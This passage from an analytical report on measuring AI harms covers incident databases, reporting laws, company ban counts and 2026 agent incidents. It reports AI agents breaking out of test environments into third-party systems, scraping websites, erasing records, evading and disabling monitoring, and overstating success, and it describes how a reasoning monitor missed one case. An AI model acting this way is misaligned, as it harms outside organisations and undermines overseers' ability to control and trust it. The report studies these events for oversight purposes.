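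The figures for cars are the strongest. American makers and operators of driverless vehicles must report certain crashes, and they reported 537 in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Nobody publishes the exact mileage, so Mengesha and colleagues estimated about 57 million miles for 2024 and 187 million for 2025, partly from Waymo's announcements and two estimates of Waymo's share of the industry. By those estimates, reported crashes fell from about 9.4 to 5.5 per million miles. Using only the larger share would lower the 2025 mileage to about 137 million, and the rate would have fallen only to about 7.5.

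The chatbot figures are much less certain. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and Mengesha and colleagues assumed the same rate for other chatbots. From OpenAI's tests of its own models, they estimated that the share of unsuitable replies fell from about 60 per cent in 2024 to 8 per cent at the end of 2025. Nearly all of the improvement in the table comes from those tests. After allowing for errors in their estimates, they calculated a 59 per cent chance that use had grown while harm per conversation fell. The equivalent figure for driverless cars was 91 per cent. The number of unsuitable conversations still rose, from about 2.4 million to 4 million.

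These examples may also make AI look better than typical harms would. Both involve a company that has a reason to improve its product and some record of how much people use it, whereas criminals don't publish the number of frauds they attempt. Mengesha and colleagues found too little data to tell which way the rate had moved for either cyberattacks on large financial firms or deepfake scams. Malicious use is the largest group in the MIT tracker, so neither the largest part of the incident count nor the count as a whole has a sound denominator.

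### What one entry can stand for

Events of different severity each count as one incident in the AI Incident Database. In December 2018 a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear repellent and put 24 Amazon workers in hospital, one of them in critical condition. In November 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, which frightened him for more than a day.

Some entries cover far more people than others. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) follows the database's practice of counting a continuing episode and any later lawsuits as one incident. Under that rule, the whole Grok scandal is one incident, although by one estimate Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour at the height of the scandal, or about 160,000 a day.

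The MIT tracker's grades show how uneven the entries are. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, used its data from June 2026, when it covered 1,498 incidents. For direct financial harm, 1,166 of them had a grade of 1, which includes cases with no reported loss, and only 10 had a grade of 5, the highest. The tracker put them in these groups:

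| Kind of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use by people | 567 | 38% |
| AI failures and limitations | 314 | 21% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 243 | 16% |
| Misinformation | 196 | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 112 | 7% |
| Human-computer interaction | 42 | 3% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 24 | 2% |

The mix of incidents has also changed. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the share caused intentionally rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share due to a system's lack of ability or robustness fell. Systems that generate images, voices or video now account for around half of reported incidents. A high count in 2021 would have meant that many systems had failed, but in 2025 it largely meant that many people had used working systems to deceive others. A chart of total incidents does not separate these two problems.

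Grouping incidents by kind and severity avoids some of this, but it leaves small counts. The database has only 10 incidents in the top financial grade, so two or three wrong grades could create or hide a trend. The tracker also counts an incident under every kind of harm it caused, so adding up the categories overstates the total. Because it rates incidents one at a time, it misses harm that builds up slowly, such as job losses.

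### How much goes unrecorded

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that a harm must pass before it enters a public database. Someone has to detect it, recognise AI as a cause, make a record, and pass that record to someone who reports it. The people who run the database then have to find the report and judge that it fits their definition of an incident.

The losses at each stage multiply. If, to use invented figures, 70 per cent of harms got through each of the six stages, only about 12 per cent would reach the database. If people then became better at recognising AI's part in a harm, and 90 per cent passed that stage, the count would rise by about 29 per cent even if the number of harms stayed the same.

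Some harms are far more likely than others to be included in public incident counts. A chatbot response that shocks an English-speaking user and goes viral has a good chance of being counted. A credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English has almost no chance, because no single victim has the money or evidence to bring a case.

Comparisons with better records give an idea of the gap. The 1,021 driverless-car incidents that companies reported to the American regulator in 2025 are nearly three times the database's total that year for every kind of AI. Most involved damage to property, and a crash can appear more than once if several companies report it, but even a third of them would nearly equal the entire database. The gap for chatbots and self-harm is wider still. A search of the database found 12 matching entries for 2025, only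 six of them about individual people, while Mengesha and colleagues estimated 4 million unsuitable conversations. (Most of those presumably led to no injury, so they are a different unit from a death or a lawsuit.)

These ratios range from about three to several hundred thousand, so they don't give a single multiplier for AI harm in general. Atherton calls all the world's reporting "a fraction" of what people experience.

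The OECD's monitor can also overcount. The same search of it found eight entries in 2024 and 77 in 2025, but after removing duplicates and general articles about chatbots, Mengesha and colleagues were left with one case in 2024 and three in 2025. Allmendinger and colleagues merged the OECD's entries with those of the AI Incident Database and a similar catalogue called AIAAIC. They also had to screen out reports in which no harm had occurred or AI had played no part, which left 9,001 incidents from 2016 to September 2026.

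### Reports required by law

A legal duty to report would make the count depend less on journalists. The American rule on driverless cars, for example, names the companies that must report and defines a reportable crash. The driving system must have been in use within 30 seconds of the crash, and the crash must have had one of several listed outcomes, such as an airbag going off, a vehicle being towed or a person going to hospital.

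Newer laws apply to AI more broadly. The deadlines for the two state laws come from *New York RAISE Act* (2026), published by The Paypers, a payments news site.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | 15 days |
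| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Such developers with annual revenue over $500 million | Much the same | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Serious incidents | 15 days, or 10 after a death and 2 for critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |

The EU's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of the law on fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Mengesha and colleagues think even this definition leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. The two state laws are narrower still and cover only a few companies.

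None of these laws was written to produce a public series. EU reports go to national authorities or the EU's AI Office, and nobody has to combine or publish them. The state laws don't require the reports to be public either, but SB 53 directs California's Office of Emergency Services to compile an anonymised summary each year from 2027. That summary could become the first official series for the most advanced models. It would probably contain too few events in most years to be a good guide to trends, but a single entry could matter a great deal.

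Requiring developers to report incidents would also miss much of what the public databases now record. Booth reports that since 2023, more than a third of the incidents in the AI Incident Database have involved an unknown developer, often because nobody found out which tool a scammer had used. A company can't report a fraud if it doesn't know its product was involved. Companies do search their own logs for misuse, but publishing the results is voluntary.

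Company filings in the United States show why it is risky to rely on companies to report the dangers of AI. Listed companies must tell investors about material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would care about. The share of S&P 500 companies naming AI as one rose from 12 per cent in 2023 to 72 per cent in 2025, but this does not mean that AI became six times as dangerous. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the filings of the companies involved, before and after each event. In half the cases, the company disclosed that kind of risk neither before nor after the incident, and companies themselves reported fewer than 2 per cent of the incidents. Companies described the risks that could hurt them, and their filings covered the kinds of risk behind 67 per cent of system failures but only 2 per cent of harms to society, such as damage to elections or to the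 news media.

Compulsory disclosure can still do some good. Allmendinger and colleagues point to American mines, where injuries fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. The reporting rule itself seems to have reduced injuries, which is good for miners but complicates the statistics.

### The counts as a guide to danger

A count of one kind of event, such as driverless-car crashes, tracks danger much better than a total of all AI incidents. But even a good count includes only harms that have already happened, so it may omit the rarest and worst ones.

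Mengesha and colleagues argue that a stable bias cancels out when an analyst compares two periods, so a database that always catches a tenth of the cases would still show the right trend. This is correct, but the bias in the news-based totals is probably not stable, because press attention to AI has been growing and the OECD has changed its method. The bias is more likely to be stable in counts of a specific harm that journalists have covered steadily or that companies must report.

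The counts give little early warning. The Zurich attack entered the database nearly two years after it happened. The OECD's hazards are a partial exception because they include near misses, but they too are counted only after they make the news. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the OECD had counted 5,312 hazards and 9,218 incidents.

The worst weakness of these counts is that they depend on how hard people look for incidents. A few more volunteers, a new language model or a scandal that sends reporters looking for similar cases can each raise the total. Atherton also worries that familiar harms will become "part of the background noise". Journalists would then stop writing about fake-video scams, and the count could fall while the scams continued.

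## Misuse and agent incidents in companies' own records

AI companies can find incidents that journalists never hear about. They log what people ask their models to do and what the models do, so they can discover a fraud nobody reported or a break-in the victim hasn't noticed. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic searched much harder for such incidents, and the number known rose sharply.

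### What a threat report includes

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish threat reports about people they have caught misusing their models, such as fraudsters, hackers and propagandists. Anthropic (2026) lists three of its reports on its Transparency Hub, a set of web pages about its safety practices. One covers a single espionage campaign, which Anthropic attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude against about 30 organisations and got into a few of them.

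These reports are useful for learning how criminals and spies use AI, but they don't show how many do. Investigators tend to pick new or serious cases, so a scam that works like many earlier ones is unlikely to appear. If one report describes five cases and the next describes ten, misuse may have doubled, or the company may have hired more investigators. The number of cases also doesn't reflect their size, since the espionage campaign counts as one case but had about 30 targets.

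### Eight times as many banned accounts

Anthropic publishes its count of banned accounts every half-year, so the count is closer to a regular series. It banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months.

| | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million | 7.9 times |
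| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 | 7.7 times |
| Bans reversed | 1,700 | 42,000 | 25 times |
| Appeals per 100 bans | 3.6 | 3.5 | about the same |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3.3% | 10.6% | 3.2 times |

The eightfold rise in Anthropic's account bans doesn't show that misuse grew eightfold. Anthropic bans accounts for breaking any of several sets of rules, including its policy on which countries can use Claude. Someone who signs up from an unsupported country to write poems can count the same as someone who uses Claude for extortion. One person can open many accounts, and a ban gives them a reason to open another, so stricter enforcement can raise the total. Claude may also have had many more users. Anthropic doesn't give the number of accounts or the reasons for the bans alongside the total, so readers can't tell how much each of these factors contributed.

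Banned users appealed at about the same rate in both periods, but the share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled. Anthropic may have started banning people on weaker evidence, which would have increased both bans and mistakes, or its staff may have become more willing to reverse bans.

Mistaken bans can't explain much of the rise, though. If Anthropic was wrong as often about people who didn't appeal as about those who did, around 1.2 million of its bans in 2026 were mistakes. That estimate is probably too high, because people who have done nothing wrong have more reason to appeal. Even that many mistakes would leave more than 10 million correct bans, about seven times the total number of bans in the previous half-year.

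Anthropic's child safety figures for 2025 and 2026 are not directly comparable because they use different units. The company reports child sexual abuse material to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such reports. Its total for July to December 2025 was 5,005 "pieces of content", and its total for January to June 2026 was 15,079 "reports". The second number is about three times the first, but if each report in 2026 contained two files on average, the number of files would have risen sixfold. A chart with two bars labelled "child safety" would hide the change of unit.

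Most of the 2026 reports also provide little evidence about AI, because about 84 per cent came from hash matching, which recognises copies of images that investigators already know. The people who uploaded those files would presumably have uploaded them to any service that accepted images.

### Eleven months without a filter

A gap in a company's monitoring may not show up in its incident totals. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on conversations with the contractors who rate and test its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* takes these details from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. About 50,000 contractors had this unfiltered access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic thought someone with bad intentions could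 probably have got a job at one of the vendors.

The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging of suspicious conversations, so nobody could have found them later without going back to the raw transcripts. The gap includes the whole second half of 2025. Anthropic's count of 1.45 million bans for those months would have been much the same whether or not a contractor was misusing a model this way.

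After Anthropic learned of the gap, it had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had typed. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either harmless or harmful purposes.

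The gap therefore probably did no harm, but Anthropic wrote that finding it made the company think other, similar problems were more likely. It also raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low.

In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip of a second failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had gained access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they had access to Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable models, again without the biological filters.

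### METR's 44 cases

Even without a malicious user, an agent can take steps that are clearly against its user's intention. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* had catalogued 44 such cases by June 2026. METR grades the cases on overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). Twenty-five cases involved both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent had effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs, so METR thought routine monitoring could have caught every case.

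The total depends on what METR chose to include. Eighteen cases came from its own tests, where it found more than 100 solutions it considered cheating and kept only the most interesting. Keeping them all would have brought the catalogue to at least 126 entries. METR also left out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour.

Another 24 cases came from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from OpenAI. Two more came from companies that shared them anonymously. The counts depend on how much each company discloses, so they don't show that Claude misbehaves seven times as often as OpenAI's models. Anthropic's system cards describe individual episodes at length, and a company that published nothing would have contributed no cases. METR used Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the cases within each grade, although seven of them came from that model's own system card.

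### How the count grew after July 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that hundreds of agents had worked together to improve their result on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic responded by searching its own records.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first search, a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. The company found three break-ins, spread over six runs, that misconfigured tests had allowed. Staff began the search on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day.

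In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a group that its first search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

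OpenAI's count of organisations affected by its agents grew as it investigated. In late July, Quartz (2026) reported that the agents had accessed four accounts on four services during the Hugging Face incident, and that OpenAI knew of nothing else as severe. OpenAI's review then found further cases, which one of Reuters' sources described as limited in scope, according to CTech. On 16 September, OpenAI released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme, with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. In late September, OpenAI said it had notified "dozens" of organisations, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). On 2 October, Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) gave a total of over 100. That total covers only notices sent by 26 September, according to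 TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

Outside groups also counted incidents. On 4 August AISI listed 19 actions that models had taken against real people and organisations during its hacking tests, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers tied all 19 to "a few connected behaviors", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*. Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics start-up, looked for traces of OpenAI's agents on the web and found that they had taken data, mostly public, from 55 websites between March and 20 September. The start-up had begun its investigation only days earlier, according to Smalley (2026), *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*.

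Mills gave the largest number on 26 September, reporting that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had done something that outside evaluators would consider problematic.

| Published in 2026 | Who counted | Number | What they counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| By June | METR | 44 | Cases that METR chose for its catalogue |
| 30 July | Anthropic | 3 | Incidents, made up of 6 test runs |
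| 4 August | AISI | 19 | Actions arising from a few behaviours |
| After 31 August | Anthropic | 4 | Incidents, made up of 7 test runs |
| 16 September | OpenAI | 6 | Written reports on unexpected behaviour |
| 26 September | Mills's sources | Tens of thousands | Problematic episodes, including failed attempts |
| 1 October | Asymmetric Security | 55 | Websites |
| 2 October | OpenAI | More than 100 | Organisations notified |

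These numbers don't form a series, because almost every row uses a different unit. The Hugging Face intrusion would count as one incident by Anthropic's method, several organisations by OpenAI's, and perhaps hundreds of entries if someone counted each agent.

### More searching, or more incidents?

Much of the activity happened well before anyone disclosed it. Anthropic's fourth incident took place in January and came to light in August. Fortune (2026) reported in September that agents had made nearly 30 edits between May and July to a chemistry wiki built by a schoolteacher. A chart of incidents by disclosure date would show a surge after July 2026, even though many of them occurred in the first half of the year.

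Companies clearly put more effort into looking for incidents in July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find rare behaviour, though it works well for common behaviour. A 5 per cent sample (an invented figure) would have about a 70 per cent chance of missing all seven runs behind Anthropic's four incidents.

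Anthropic has since built a classifier that monitors for attempts to leave a test environment, blocks them and alerts a person. It should prevent some incidents, but it will also record attempts that would previously have gone unnoticed, so Anthropic's count of attempts could rise while its models do less damage.

A full search takes a lot of time and resources. OpenAI is analysing roughly 50 petabytes of data and has said that the review could take months, according to IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that few developers could manage a search on Anthropic's scale, and that legal duties to report an incident begin only once a company knows about it. A company that doesn't search will therefore have a shorter record of incidents, and fewer legal duties to report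 them, than one that does.

### Six runs in 141,006

Six runs in 141,006 is a rate of about 4.3 per 100,000. A wider search brought the total to seven runs in 481 million transcripts, or about 1.5 per 100 million, which is some 2,900 times lower. The rate fell because the denominator changed, not because Claude became safer. The first denominator contains only hacking tests in which the model might have reached the internet, while the second includes a vast number of transcripts in which the model was doing something else or had no way to reach an outside system.

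| Event | Counted among | Rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access, Anthropic's first search | 141,006 hacking-test runs | 4.3 |
| Unauthorised access, Anthropic's wider search | 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 0.0015 |
| The same seven runs | 9.2 million transcripts picked out for review | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 trying to leave a sandbox | Test runs that it couldn't solve any other way | 1,500 |
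| Severe evasion of monitoring by a coding agent | 8,600 real coding sessions | about 2,000 |

The 1,500 comes from the 1.5 per cent that Mills quotes from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5. That rate measures propensity in a situation that testers built to tempt the model. The last row comes from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study by the research lab Transluce. The study found severe evasion of monitoring in around 2 per cent of sessions and severe overstatement of success in a similar share. It counts an agent that merges code without permission, which Anthropic's search for break-ins at other organisations would not.

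Even 4.3 per 100,000 doesn't measure how likely Claude is to attack a real system when it has the chance. Calculating that would require the number of runs in which the internet connection really was open, which Anthropic hasn't published. If there were 1,000 such runs, the rate would be 0.6 per cent, or 600 per 100,000. The lower figure is the one a safety engineer needs to find out how often Anthropic's testing goes wrong, but a researcher studying how the models behave needs something like the higher one.

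The six runs also weren't independent. Four were repeats of a single test and attacked the same target, so there were three separate events, or 2.1 per 100,000. A count that small is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4 to 6 per 100,000. If Anthropic repeated the exercise next year and found one incident or seven, the difference could easily be due to chance.

No published figure shows how many tests produced the "tens of thousands" of episodes, but even a low rate of misbehaviour can produce a count that large over enough tests. Mills's sources said that companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more. A model that misbehaved in 1.5 per cent of a million runs would produce 15,000 episodes. Some of the testing behind the total also resembled red-teaming, which METR's catalogue leaves out.

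### The case that little harm was done

The companies have good grounds for saying that the totals make the events sound worse than they were. Mills's sources couldn't link most of the tens of thousands of episodes to any real-world harm, and the total includes failed attempts. OpenAI told the Associated Press that a notice from the company doesn't mean the recipient had a security incident (Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*). For instance, when its agents visited two websites run by the American financial regulator, they read public information, and OpenAI found no sign that they had changed anything.

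Anthropic adds that its four incidents happened in unusual conditions. In the tests, Claude was told to break into a system, was wrongly told that it had no internet access, and ran without the safeguards in released products. Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. It also found no sign that Claude pursued goals of its own or tried to hide what it had done.

The severity of the worst known cases has also risen much less than the number of cases. In October, after notifying more than 100 organisations, OpenAI still ranked the Hugging Face incident as its most severe. Anthropic's preliminary view is that its fourth incident was no worse than the first three. If much worse incidents were common, the companies should have found some in these later searches.

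Even so, the known incidents were not harmless. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a model got into a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. OpenAI's agents posted 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users on the open web.

### The case that worse ones are missing

A record of "no known harm" may only mean that no one was in a position to notice any. Neither of the first two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the intrusion. METR warns that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or chose not to report.

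OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki earlier in 2026, and the company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Nolan (2026) reports that unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. Transluce, rather than OpenAI, announced that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education website. Anthropic removed one incident entirely from the public version of its August risk report, although Claude, which the company had asked to review the draft, judged the incident among the most informative about the models' alignment.

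Some misbehaviour also makes detection harder. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors, which read a model's written reasoning after the event, would have caught its first three incidents. They missed the Mythos 5 case, which concerns the company most, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Monitors that block actions in real time reliably caught these behaviours. Asymmetric Security found evidence that OpenAI's agents had used tactics to erase records. In October, *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system* (Rao, 2026) reported a disclosure of a kind of act that METR had not found in any of its 44 cases, so the worst recorded incidents are now more severe in at least one respect.

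Both companies also changed their explanations. OpenAI at first understood the Hugging Face intrusion mainly as a security problem. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* later attributed it to models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. In July Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure, saying Claude had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. After a fuller analysis, it concluded that Claude had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. It now regrets making strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote. Both companies' first accounts described the events correctly but made the cause seem too mild.

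The lack of further incidents is stronger evidence for some companies than for others. For Anthropic's past tests, the wider search is evidence that nothing much worse happened, because it covered about 3,400 times as many transcripts as the first search and found nothing new of that severity. It also found all four known incidents again, which partially checks its accuracy. But four incidents are a small test, since a search that caught only 80 per cent of such incidents would still find all four about 41 per cent of the time. The search also started from signs of internet access, so it was poorly suited to finding misbehaviour that stayed inside Anthropic's own systems.

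OpenAI's review is less far along, and outsiders found some cases before the company did, which is a reason to expect more. For most other developers there is little evidence either way. Transluce invites volunteers to post findings, and one October entry in its *Incident Investigations* describes models, including Grok 4.5, from three other developers trying to get round websites' restrictions during benchmark runs. The volunteers could not establish that any attempt succeeded. They also found activity by agents whose model and operator they couldn't identify. No company can explain that activity from its records until it recognises the agents as its own.

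Independent access would help settle the question. METR's October review of part of Anthropic's August risk report relied solely on the company's internal version of that report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic redacted nothing. For the four incidents, METR has a stronger arrangement that, for an initial eight weeks, gives it wide access to transcripts and lets employees share confidential information with it.

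### Whether these records can guide anyone

The number of banned accounts is a poor measure of danger, because an account that breaks a regional rule counts as much as one that helps an attacker. Agent incidents are a better measure, since an agent that breaks into a company's systems during a test has shown both the ability and the propensity to do so. But these incidents are weak evidence of how likely such a break-in would be with the usual safeguards on.

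Company records are weakest for comparisons over time. Anthropic's child safety figures changed units between one half-year and the next, and no two of the 2026 agent counts share both a unit and a method. Unlike newspapers and public databases, however, companies can keep their transcripts. When a company improves its search, it can run the new search on old transcripts, much as METR re-runs older models on new tasks. Anthropic did some of this when its wider search reached back to January. A yearly figure for one kind of incident, from one fixed kind of test, with every year searched by the newest method, would be a far better series than any now public.

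These records could also give earlier warning than the news can. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious agent activity on 27 June, more than three weeks before the company disclosed the intrusion. Staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test. A month before that, an internal team had seen agents reach the internet when they weren't allowed to. In HSE's terms these were small failures of a safeguard, but the people who knew about them didn't treat them as warnings.

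All of these figures depend heavily on how hard each company looked for incidents. Anthropic's effort can be partly measured because it published how many transcripts it searched, how it chose them and which incident it missed the first time. Its count of four is therefore more informative than a count of zero from a company that publishes no such details.

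## What a quiet record of harm can show

The incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic found in 2026 did little damage compared with the disasters people fear. No known epidemic or power grid collapse has resulted from AI in the four years that ChatGPT has been available. Many people take comfort in this, arguing that the danger must be small because very dangerous AI would have caused a disaster by now.

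The reasoning is partly sound. A quiet record is evidence of safety if a dangerous technology would probably have caused more harm. The strength of that evidence depends on how often disasters would happen if the warnings were right, and most of the feared disasters would be rare even then.

### Four years without a disaster

Suppose disasters happen at random, at a steady average rate of λ a year. The chance of getting through *t* years without one is e^(−λ*t*). By the usual convention, a rate is compatible with a quiet record at 95 per cent confidence if it would produce such a record at least 5 per cent of the time. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives the highest compatible rate, about 3/*t* a year.

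| Quiet years | Highest compatible rate | Chance of at least one disaster in a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 a year | 95% |
| 4 | 0.75 a year | 53% |
| 10 | 0.3 a year | 26% |
| 30 | 0.1 a year | 10% |
| 300 | 0.01 a year | 1% |

Four years without a disaster can't rule out, at this level of confidence, that a disaster is slightly more likely than not in any given year. That is no reason to think the risk is that high, because the same four years are also compatible with a risk of zero.

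The record of harm from AI looks quiet if we count only disasters, but recorded AI incidents of all sizes more than doubled from 2023 to 2025, according to *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026).

### How far quiet years should change a belief

How much the record should change someone's mind depends on what they believed before and which possibilities they are comparing. By Bayes' theorem, the new odds between two hypotheses are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the record's probability under one hypothesis to its probability under the other.

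Suppose someone thinks the yearly chance of an AI disaster is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 10 per cent. Three years without a disaster would have a 97.0 per cent chance of happening under the lower figure (0.99 cubed) and a 72.9 per cent chance under the higher one (0.9 cubed). After three such years, the odds move from 50–50 to about 57–43 in favour of the lower figure, and the person's estimate of the chance of a disaster next year falls only from 5.5 to 4.9 per cent. Reaching odds of 95 to 5 would take about 31 quiet years in total. A disaster in the fourth year would raise the probability of the higher figure from 43 to 88 per cent.

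Quiet years are much stronger evidence against high estimates of the yearly chance of disaster. If the choice were between 1 per cent and 50 per cent a year, the same three years would move even odds to about 89–11 in favour of 1 per cent. Anyone who expected AI disasters to be common should have changed their mind by now, but someone who put the chance at 10 per cent a year has less reason to.

Safety tests have the same asymmetry. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) uses a set of 520 tests to compare two possibilities, that a model produces harmful output at a given rate or at half that rate. If the rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, a clean result, with no harmful outputs, multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14. If they are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000, a clean result multiplies those odds by only about 1.03, but a single harmful output nearly doubles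 the odds in favour of the higher rate. A harmful output that testers can reproduce also proves that the failure is possible, and no clean result can rule out a failure.

### When the danger grows with capability

These calculations assume that the yearly chance of disaster stays the same. If it rises as AI becomes more capable, the quiet years were the safest ones and are a poor guide to the next few.

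*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses a rising danger of this kind to study how fast companies should develop AI. The catastrophe it considers is an irreversible loss of human control. Its "hazard rate", a term used in the statistical rather than the engineering sense, is the chance per month that the catastrophe happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. Monthly rates add up, so a constant rate of 0.01 a month comes to 0.12 over a year, and the probability of catastrophe in that year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 per cent.

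An invented example shows how little a quiet record helps in detecting a rising danger. In one world, the rate of harm is 1 per cent every year. In the other, it starts at 0.5 per cent and doubles every year.

| | Steady danger | Doubling danger |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly rate, years 1 to 4 | 1% throughout | 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 4% |
| Chance that all four years are quiet | 96% | 93% |
| Yearly rate, years 5 to 8 | 1% throughout | 8%, 16%, 32%, 64% |
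| Chance of a disaster in years 5 to 8 | 4% | 70% |

If these two worlds start out equally likely, four quiet years shift the odds only to 51–49, although the chance of a disaster in the next four years is 4 per cent in one and 70 per cent in the other. The 95 per cent upper limit on the rate of disasters is also higher if the danger doubles every year. After four quiet years, it is about 1.6 disasters in the latest year and 3.2 in the next, compared with 0.75 a year if the rate is steady.

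The danger may not grow this way. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, safety research lowers the hazard rate and keeps protecting later, stronger models. Better defences could do the same. But the quiet record hardly helps us decide whether danger is growing, so evidence for either view has to come from elsewhere, such as tests of dangerous abilities and safeguards.

A quiet record is better evidence about a model that people have used widely for a long time. New models don't build up much of that use, since a successor can arrive within weeks.

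### Predictions that didn't come true

Quiet years can also count against the theories behind the warnings. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that after 60 years, none of the developments needed for an AI catastrophe has appeared. Its examples are recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better versions of itself, and strategic misalignment, in which AI deliberately works against its developers' aims. The paper rejects the reply that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" and concludes that people should become more sceptical of near-term catastrophe.

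If a theory implies that something is likely by a certain date and it doesn't happen, the theory should lose credibility. Suppose one forecaster put an 80 per cent chance on some development by the end of 2025 and another put it at 20 per cent. If the date passes without it, someone who had trusted both equally should now favour the second by 80 to 20. That is a much bigger shift than three quiet years produced in the example above, because the first forecaster gave the development a high probability by a fixed date. Real forecasts have failed this way, including those that overestimated how many beginners with AI would finish the laboratory tasks, and this is a good reason to give such estimates less weight.

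The argument from 60 years is weaker. Under a theory that ties the danger to very capable AI, a disaster in 1985 was very unlikely, so the lack of one is no evidence against the theory. The same is true of some recent forecasts. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that puts the probability of catastrophe at 75 per cent over a full-speed "takeoff", a period of very rapid AI progress. Quiet years before a takeoff are no evidence against that estimate.

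The evidence in *Humanity in the Age of AI* also stops in 2025, and the paper accepts that progress could speed up later. In 2026 AI agents broke into outside systems, and some disabled a monitoring system. People disagree about what these agents were trying to do, but the incidents make it harder to say that nothing resembling strategic misalignment has appeared.

Sceptics still have a fair complaint about warnings with no date. If a theory doesn't specify what we should see before a catastrophe, and roughly when, even a long period without harm couldn't count against it.

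### Would the damage show up in the totals?

Unlike rare disasters, cybercrime already does so much damage that AI could add a great deal without visibly changing the total. In the GovAI study *Global Cybercrime Damages*, Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) examined 27 estimates of cybercrime's annual cost, which ranged from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions, and then built their own.

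| Part of the estimate | Yearly cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Losses to individuals | about $200 billion | A survey of about 10,000 American adults in 2020, scaled up to the world |
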